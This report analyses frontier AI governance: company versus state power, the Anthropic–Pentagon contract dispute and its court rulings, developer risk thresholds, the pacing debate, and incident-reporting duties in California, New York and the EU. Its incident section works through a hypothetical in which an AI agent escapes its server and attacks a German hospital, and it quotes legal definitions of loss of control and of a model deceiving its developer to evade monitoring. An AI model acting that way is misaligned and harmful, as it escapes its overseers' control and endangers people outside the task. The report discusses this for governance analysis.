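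Whether gaps in governance matter depends on the harm. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue in *The AI power paradox* that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because a single dangerous model could do untold damage. Climate change differs, they say, because every country's effort adds to the total. Their argument is persuasive for a model whose weights anyone can copy, and a polycentric system would handle that case badly. It is less persuasive for a biased hiring tool, because a country that bans the tool protects its own job applicants whatever its neighbours do. They propose at least three overlapping international regimes, for scientific advice, arms control and crisis response, so they do not expect one central authority to close the gaps either.

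### The claim that companies rival states

In their essay, political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI developer Inflection AI, describe an emerging "technopolar" order in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that states once reserved for themselves. They argue that outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who has access to them and where they run, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building.

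Developers also have the advantage of speed. The European Union took a decade or more to produce its main rules for internet platforms, while Bremmer and Suleyman report that the computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. Governments would not regain control if today's leading firms declined. Models become cheaper to run and easy to copy, so many smaller developers would probably replace those firms, and they would be even harder to supervise. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that the AI revolution will take place outside government whether or not today's leading firms stay dominant.

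Their remedy is to bring companies into international summits and have them sign any agreements. They concede that companies may lack the legitimacy that states derive from democracy or a social contract, that states should keep a final veto over policy, and that voluntary pledges are no substitute for binding law. They also warn against regulatory capture. That danger is real here, because the proposal includes regulated companies in the negotiations and the head of one of those companies helped write it.

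The exception for China weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. They write that China has integrated its technology companies into the state and may therefore keep some control over AI. If so, the technology does not by itself put companies beyond government control, and the difference between China and other countries is political. Chesterman reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that only China has successfully broken up technology companies. Its campaign from 2020 to 2023 cut trillions of dollars from their share values, and Alibaba split into six entities. When he wrote, American authorities had cases pending against Google, Apple and Amazon and had lost others against Microsoft and Meta. He thinks American and EU authorities might be unwilling to bear the costs that Chinese authorities accepted. China's example shows that a determined state can break up a technology company, but not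 that doing so serves the public.

Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Technology companies have less economic and military power, but he considers their global cultural and political influence arguably greater. In 1858, after a rebellion in India, the British Parliament passed a single statute that dissolved the East India Company and transferred its territories, armies and administration to the Crown.

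The comparison supports both sides because the company governed the people in its territories but was itself a British company that Parliament could abolish by law. Frontier developers may similarly be controllable by their home state but not by a small host state. Parliament acted only after a revolt had made private rule untenable, so a state's ultimate power over a company may do little to prevent the first disaster.

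In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman argues that states still matter because they can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on firms. But their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most", and companies still make the decisive choices about frontier models. He adds that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success, which gives governments a reason not to use their powers.

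Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, reply that companies will not replace states. However rich a technology company becomes, it cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty, because states recognise only one another as legitimate political authorities and protect that status. Srivastava and Bullock expect public and private power to become entangled. The European Union, for example, regulates American technology companies in the name of "digital sovereignty" and also works with them to build its own "sovereign cloud". On this view, a company can gain power without a state losing it.

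Recognition alone would not restrain a developer, but developers also need things that states protect or provide. A developer's ownership of its weights and its contracts with customers are worth little without courts to enforce them. A company can hire guards and write its own terms of service, but it cannot jail a thief who takes its weights, so it needs police, and it needs a government's help if a foreign intelligence service takes them. Börzel notes that companies expect a minimum of security and order before they do business in a country, which is one reason few would move to a place with no effective government.

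Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list physical inputs that a state could withhold, including chips, public cloud resources and electricity from state-backed grids. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the level when the forecast was made. States already restrict chip exports. Cutting a domestic developer off from the grid is so far only theoretical, and a government that did it would sacrifice the jobs, tax revenue and military advantages it hoped to gain from AI. Singh and Reuel describe the relationship between states and AI companies as two-way, because governments subsidise the companies and shield them from competition law, while the companies supply governments with surveillance and military technology.

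Companies also have leverage, especially over smaller states. They can lobby, keep their models closed to inspection or threaten to move. Singh and Reuel cite Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, and suggest that such dependence could deter strict oversight. The United States, by contrast, has jurisdiction over the companies' headquarters, the chip designers and many of the data centres. The claim that companies rival states is therefore more plausible for Singapore than for the United States or China.

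A developer can depend on the state without being governed by it. It may rely on American courts for every contract it signs and still decide for itself how thoroughly to test a model. This dependence gives a government a means of enforcement if it decides what it wants the developer to do.

### AI systems as a fourth kind of actor

This report has so far treated AI as something that companies own and states may regulate. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. It compares AI systems to corporations, which the law came to treat as actors because people were already negotiating with them and needed someone to hold responsible.

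A system passes their test if other actors must organise their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. One example is a bank that freezes an account because its fraud-detection system flagged a transaction. Markets do not qualify, because a market has no clear boundary and nobody can attribute a particular decision to it. To manage the resulting four-way balance of power, they propose a polycentric system of checks and balances modelled on federalism and the separation of powers.

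The test gives different results for different parties. The customer with the frozen account can't override the system, but the bank chose to install it and can overrule it or switch it off, so for the bank it is still a tool. The test also covers navigation software and hiring filters, which are far less advanced than frontier AI, so it measures how much people rely on a system rather than how capable it is.

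The comparison with corporations is also weak because an AI system, unlike a corporation, has no assets from which to pay a fine. Calling the system an actor could make it easier for the bank to disown the decision, which is the opposite of what corporate personhood was for. Chesterman's proposal that every system remain attributable to a person, company or state avoids this problem.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues have a stronger case if a system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. Srivastava and Bullock discuss the possibility that AI agents will pursue goals that neither their developers nor any government chose, and that people will be unable to control them. Regulating the developer would then not be enough to control the agent once it was running. Even so, such agents would need governing, and their existence would not provide anyone new to do it.

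### Doing the task and having the right to do it

An arrangement's effectiveness, or how far it achieves its goal, is separate from its legitimacy. Legitimacy can mean either that people accept an authority's decisions as binding or that the authority has a good claim to make them, for example because the people affected elected it. Several of the arguments above concern only effectiveness or only legitimacy. Börzel's argument about substitutes is mainly about effectiveness, and Srivastava and Bullock's point about the United Nations is about legitimacy.

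Suppose a developer builds a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks and lets only 50 organisations use it, so they can repair their systems first. This may prevent a great deal of crime. But the developer has also decided whose hospitals and power stations get protection first, and people in the countries it left out had no vote and have nowhere to appeal. A ministry might have drawn up a worse list, but citizens could have questioned the minister and voted the government out.

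A dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic raised a similar question. Chesterman recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the company's model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A private company was trying to set limits on the armed forces of an elected government. People who fear those uses may welcome the objection, but another company could use the same kind of leverage for ends they would dislike. Anthropic can reasonably claim a right to decide what it sells, but that right gives it no authority to decide what an army may do. When few suppliers can provide the technology, however, deciding what to sell can come close to deciding what the army can do.

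Governments can fall short on either count too, and Börzel does not assume that they always pursue the public interest. In her account, they differ from private actors because they have to justify their actions in its name and face political or legal sanctions if they fail. A legislature can also commit an independent agency or a professional association to public ends by delegating a task to it, so the mandate need not come directly from an election. A private testing body could therefore gain a good deal of legitimacy from a law that sets its task and allows people to challenge its decisions, but a state would have to pass that law. Without such a law, private rule-making risks being informal, closed to outsiders and unaccountable, even if the rules are sensible.

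How much private parties can govern without the state depends on the task. Few people would object if competing developers agreed on a format for reporting software faults, because hardly anyone would lose by it. But private experts are not entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for faster medical research, even if they know more than legislators about the size of the risk.

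### What each view predicts for frontier AI

If self-regulation depends on the threat of law, developers will restrain themselves less as legislation becomes less likely. The most informative test is a period in which their home government rules out new laws, because a voluntary safety commitment made while a bill is pending is consistent with this view and most others. Inexpensive measures might survive such a period, but expensive ones should lapse. If a developer paused valuable work when no law was likely, that would be evidence against the view, unless the developer was worried about lawsuits, a foreign regulator or the next government.

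If functional equivalents can replace the threat, developers will still restrain themselves without it, but unevenly. They will guard first against harms that lose them money or customers, such as theft of their weights or a scandal involving a well-known product. They will do less about harms spread thinly across the public or hard to trace. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals should behave more cautiously than those that publish their weights for anyone to download. If the restraint comes from foreign regulation, developers will meet its requirements in the markets it covers and may drop them elsewhere, unless keeping two versions of a product costs more than it saves.

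The claim that companies rival states implies that a government determined to regulate them will fail. It will pass a law and try to enforce it, then either back down or find that developers carry on much as before. Inaction is weaker evidence, because a government may disagree with regulation. It supports the claim only if officials wanted to act and gave up because the companies could hurt them by leaving, withholding a service or damaging the economy. Researchers should also compare results across states of different sizes, because if small host states fail where the United States or China succeeds, the obstacle is the small states' lack of leverage and not a general decline of the state.

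Treating AI systems as actors in their own right would become more useful if a system's developer, its users and the government could not easily change how it behaves even when they all wanted to. As long as the developer can retrain the system or shut it down, the developer remains the party to be governed.

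## Goal setting and who does it for frontier AI

For frontier AI, goal setting means deciding what people may use the systems for, how dangerous a model may be before its developer holds it back, and how fast development should go. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, companies and the executive branch made most of these decisions through contracts, company policies and presidential announcements.

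### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

Legislatures have set some limits on how AI can be used. The EU's AI Act bans practices such as social scoring, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on those uses depend on other laws and on what a government agrees with its supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense failed to agree on such limits.

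Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

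Only the contract held the department to these limits. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security customers gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company would probably have learned of a violation only from someone inside the government. The department saw no security problem in the restrictions at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

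In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The following January the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an equivalent clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

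On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence.

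The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it plainly covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. By then the Pentagon had signed a deal with OpenAI. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, notes that the deal came within hours of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic and had apparently similar safeguards. He adds that no independent party can verify either company's terms.

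### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

The California case concerned a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, aimed at the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The government did not answer that evidence and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. The court concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's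 right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. They had also penalised the company without first giving it a hearing.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. The majority reasoned, without asking whether Anthropic meant any harm, that the way the company trains Claude could constrain military operations even if it never touched the model again. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports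 that the majority found the department's worry reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms.

The majority also saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this act requires malicious intent too. She had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

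Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding.

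The California judge accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes, and the appeals court decided what a secretary may treat as a security risk. Neither court decided who should choose the military uses of AI. The appeals ruling still raises the cost of insisting on limits, because a supplier that does so may lose its own defence contracts and its place in other companies' contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that threatens to suspend service over unpaid bills.

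### Who is entitled to decide on military uses

The case for the government is mainly about authority. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried argues that terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are too imprecise for a supplier to define. Their meaning is a legal and political judgement that democracies leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier wrote its own rules, one operation might comply with one company's policy and violate another's, and officers might discover this during a crisis. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work with it, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

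Michael went further and claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an attack. But the call would have allowed an exception to a prohibition, so without it the department would have had less freedom under the contract.

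Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he defended Anthropic's two limits on different grounds. For autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude makes mistakes and that Anthropic knows its failure modes best. Manufacturers commonly tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and doing so requires expertise but no public mandate. For surveillance, he argued partly from reliability but also from the view that the law was out of date, and a supplier has no special authority on that question.

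The democratic argument for allowing "all lawful uses" is that it lets lawmakers set the limits. Congress could settle the surveillance question by restricting what agencies may do with AI, whichever company supplies it. The argument is weaker where lawmakers have not yet considered what the technology can do, which was Amodei's complaint.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Yet he had told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, which implies that Anthropic had little leverage. Changing supplier would still take time. Alais quotes a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre calling Claude the most widely deployed AI system in the US military.

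Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations think the government's victory will make AI less safe. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Alais doubts that either side should decide. He calls the result "governance by procurement", in which the people under surveillance, including those outside the United States, have no formal way to contest the terms.

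### Developers' danger thresholds

Developers have had more freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. Several publish a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, severity levels for each, and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

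Suppose a new model breaks into eight of ten well-defended test systems without help. OpenAI's staff must decide whether the test systems resemble real ones and whether eight is "many". An internal advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process.

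In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Under such a policy, crossing the most serious threshold does not by itself prevent a release.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid such a declaration, which makes it more credible than an assurance that a model is safe. But OpenAI itself wrote the definition, judged the evidence and decided that its safeguards were good enough. A rival with an equally capable model could use a different definition or none. Outsiders could check OpenAI's judgement only if the company gave them access. OpenAI can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards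 fell short. According to Alais, the designers of Anthropic's policy saw it as a temporary testbed for practices that they hoped binding regulation would eventually require.

The main laws on frontier AI set thresholds for which developers they cover, and largely let those developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks, but under the accompanying code of practice, each signatory defines its own risk levels and criteria for accepting them. California's law on frontier AI likewise requires large developers to publish their risk thresholds but does not prescribe them.

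A government can also judge a single model without having a general threshold. Fried recounts that on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a restricted version for the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government access to future models before release.

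Unlike OpenAI's declaration, this order had legal force and affected users around the world. It was no easier to check, because the government did not publicly explain its technical reasons. Anthropic complained that other companies' models had comparable flaws. Because the government published no threshold, Anthropic's rivals and customers could not tell what would trigger the next order.

### The 2026 debate on pace

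In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

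Evaluators may make development safer, but they do not slow it. Coordination was the proposal that would have changed the pace, but no company can coordinate alone. A developer that slows down by itself falls behind its rivals, and an agreement among several developers to slow down may conflict with competition law. They would probably want the government's permission, and might want the government to bind companies that refused to join.

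The federal government did not offer to lead such an effort. The Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reported that the president promised not to hold the technology back. The heads of two leading U.S. developers had asked for a slower pace, but he refused to impose one, so each company continued to set its own.

The most obvious explanation is a lack of will. With the June order, the federal government showed that it could take two of the world's most capable models offline overnight. Fried reports that days later it asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6's release while federal agencies ran security tests, and OpenAI accepted a supervised rollout. Officials with these powers could have done something about pace if the president had wanted them to.

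However, they had shown only that they could stop customers from using a finished model. Anthropic could have continued training its successor throughout. Slowing development itself requires a way to measure its speed, and OpenAI argued in June that policymakers had no reliable measure of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. A cruder rule, such as a cap on training compute, would require less information, but inspectors would still have to find out who was exceeding it. A president who changed his mind might therefore be able to halt releases quickly but take much longer to regulate the speed of research.

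The United States also lacks jurisdiction over foreign developers. Fried cites an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, which counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and warns that anyone can download their models. An American law would not slow these developers, and a president who cares about staying ahead of China may see that as a reason not to slow American companies either. An agreement with China might change both the lack of jurisdiction and the reluctance to regulate at home.

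Trump's refusal is also a goal. Peters asks whether a society ends up with a ranking of its priorities, and an elected president who puts speed ahead of caution has offered one. People who think the ranking is reckless can argue that the government chose badly, which is different from failing to choose. They can also object that a president's promise is a poor substitute for a vote in Congress.

### Promoting and restraining the same companies

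Trump's promise described only part of his government's policy. The government wanted American developers to advance quickly, but it also wanted to control who used their products and on what terms. These aims conflicted in its treatment of Anthropic. In February Hegseth threatened both to declare the company essential to national security and to declare it a danger to national security. His department was still negotiating on 4 March, a day after signing the designation, and Michael wrote to Amodei that "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. In June the government restricted foreign access to the company's newest models.

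The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the continued cooperation as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own product. But the appeals court thought the cooperation was too limited to matter, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Another interpretation is that the government was fairly consistent in wanting the best models on its own terms. That would explain why it threatened both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it, and why it lifted the June order after securing early access to future models. It would also mean that some of the government's restrictions had little to do with protecting the public from dangerous AI. The Pentagon's restrictions punished Anthropic for keeping two safeguards, though the June order did lead to stronger safeguards.

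A state can promote an industry and still regulate it well, as aviation shows, but its officials need to know which aim comes first when the two conflict. Otherwise, a company's treatment may depend on which official it deals with, and the company cannot easily tell whether caution will help or hurt its chances of winning a contract.

### What OpenAI's blueprint would commit it to

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation published in June, argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

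The blueprint would require large developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety policies, report serious incidents, protect unreleased weights and pay for an independent audit every year. They would face enforceable penalties for violations and would get no blanket protection from liability. Once CAISI, the government's AI evaluator, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. Certified outside assessors would also examine developers periodically, including their internal use of powerful systems.

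The developer would still decide whether to release a model. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". A company that rejected its advice would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. CAISI could often miss deadlines unless Congress added to its current budget, as OpenAI also recommends. The new federal law would override state laws on the same risks, which would benefit developers even if CAISI remained weak.

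A new agency with the power to block releases might lack the expertise to judge a model, or take so long that useful products never appeared. The Anthropic dispute suggests a political risk too, since an administration that wanted to punish a critic could find grounds to withhold approval. Congress could guard against this with published criteria, a right of appeal and an agency head whom the president could not easily dismiss.

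The blueprint would also allow CAISI to gain new responsibilities, and Congress could later use CAISI's findings to limit the pace of AI development. Until then, OpenAI would owe the public information and an explanation, but it would still decide how fast to develop its models and when to release them. These commitments are part of a proposal, so OpenAI can decline to follow any that do not become law.

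## Coherence between agencies, levels of government and countries

The federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would override state laws on the same risks. How much that would help depends on how badly the existing rules conflict. Some conflicts make it impossible for a developer to comply with every rule, as when one authority tells it to publish a document that another tells it to keep secret. In others, the developer can comply with every rule, but one authority's policy defeats another's, as when one agency urges companies to be careful and another penalises a supplier for being careful.

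Both problems can arise between the agencies of one government, between a national government and its states or provinces, and between countries. A single accident at a frontier developer can involve all three, because the developer may have to report it to several authorities that define an accident differently.

### One incident under three sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to the law-firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than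 10²⁶ calculations and put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In the European Union, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines, but signing it is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must still report without undue delay and find another way to show that it complies with the act.

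Suppose that a large American developer has signed the EU code and sells its model in California, New York and Europe. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The company's engineers give one of its agents a routine programming task on an internal server. At nine in the morning on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules will apply, they discover that the agent left the server and broke into the network of a German hospital. As far as they know, nobody is hurt, and the agent did not try to deceive them.

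The text of the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
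- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it.

None of these has happened by Monday morning, so the company does not have to report to California. It does not have to report to New York either, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The stricter EU code counts a cyberattack as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company has five days from learning of its model's involvement, until Saturday 6 March, to tell the AI Office.

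At noon on Wednesday the hospital reports that the break-in disabled a monitor, injuring a patient. The incident is now a loss of control that caused an injury. Neither state's definition depends on where the injury occurred, so the incident qualifies even though the patient is in Germany. New York gives the company 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that a critical incident has happened, so its report is due by noon on Saturday. California gives it 15 days from discovery, until 18 March.

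| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty in force; code voluntary |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Cyberattack, nobody hurt | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | 5 days |
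| Loss of control, one person seriously injured | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Loss of control, one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, nobody hurt | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | 2 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |

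The 24-hour rule would apply if the agent could still switch off monitors. Neither state names the authority to contact, so the company would have to work out that it should probably contact the German police. After its first report, the company would have to send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The two states allow follow-up reports but do not require them.

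The company can meet all these duties by reporting to everyone by noon on Saturday. The European report requires the most detail, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The state reports require little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law-firm briefing on the RAISE Act criticizes "another unique state standard", but the extra work is modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

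The differences between the thresholds matter more than the differences between the deadlines. Between Monday and Wednesday, an agent escaped from a Californian company's server and attacked a hospital, and California had no legal right to be told. If the monitor had kept working, the company might never have had to tell either state. If the company had trained the model with half the computation needed for the state laws to apply, it would have had to report only in Europe.

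A company might also hesitate to report early for fear of incriminating itself. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In the two American states, failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and in New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

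### Who passes the information on

Three authorities may end up with three accounts of the same incident, and none has to share its account with the others. California's law allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it does not mention New York or the European Commission. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies as it sees fit. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws for understandable security reasons, so another hospital with the same weakness might not learn of the incident.

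California also divides the work among its agencies. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents, the attorney general receives reports from company employees and can sue, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legal definitions. If an employee's warning and an incident report concern the same model, someone has to connect them. New York puts most of these jobs in one office, which can also write rules. Large developers pay its running costs, so it depends less on annual budgets than the federal evaluator, CAISI, does.

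In Europe, the division is between models and the products built on them. If a manufacturer puts a frontier model into a high-risk product, a serious incident may fall under a different article of the AI Act, with its own reporting duty. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that duty but not the one for frontier models. It is meant to match the OECD's reporting framework, so that companies and officials in different countries can describe incidents in similar terms.

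### A common baseline close to industry practice

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares a wider set of nine frameworks, as they stood in June 2026, to find where they agree. Six are state bills: SB 53 and its failed predecessor SB 1047 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU code, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal for legislation by Anthropic. The comparison records which measures each framework contains and which companies, models and harms it covers.

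Every governance framework requires the developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the dangers of its models and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all also require the developer to protect its model weights from theft, and most protect employees who report dangers.

CSIS also found that mostly the modest bills became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the data centres that rented them computing power. Experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill from the same sponsor that mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. New York legislators dropped the RAISE Act's requirement to hire outside evaluators and its ban on deploying models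 that pose too high a risk. Illinois is a partial exception, because its newly approved law requires independent audits.

The modest laws resemble what the leading companies were already doing. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks as a best practice, but that some developers did not report enough. The law makes the practice compulsory and penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it. In Börzel's terms, the state has adopted private rules, though each company still decides what it promises in its framework.

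New York's amendments brought its law even closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly because New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, but one document could satisfy both states.

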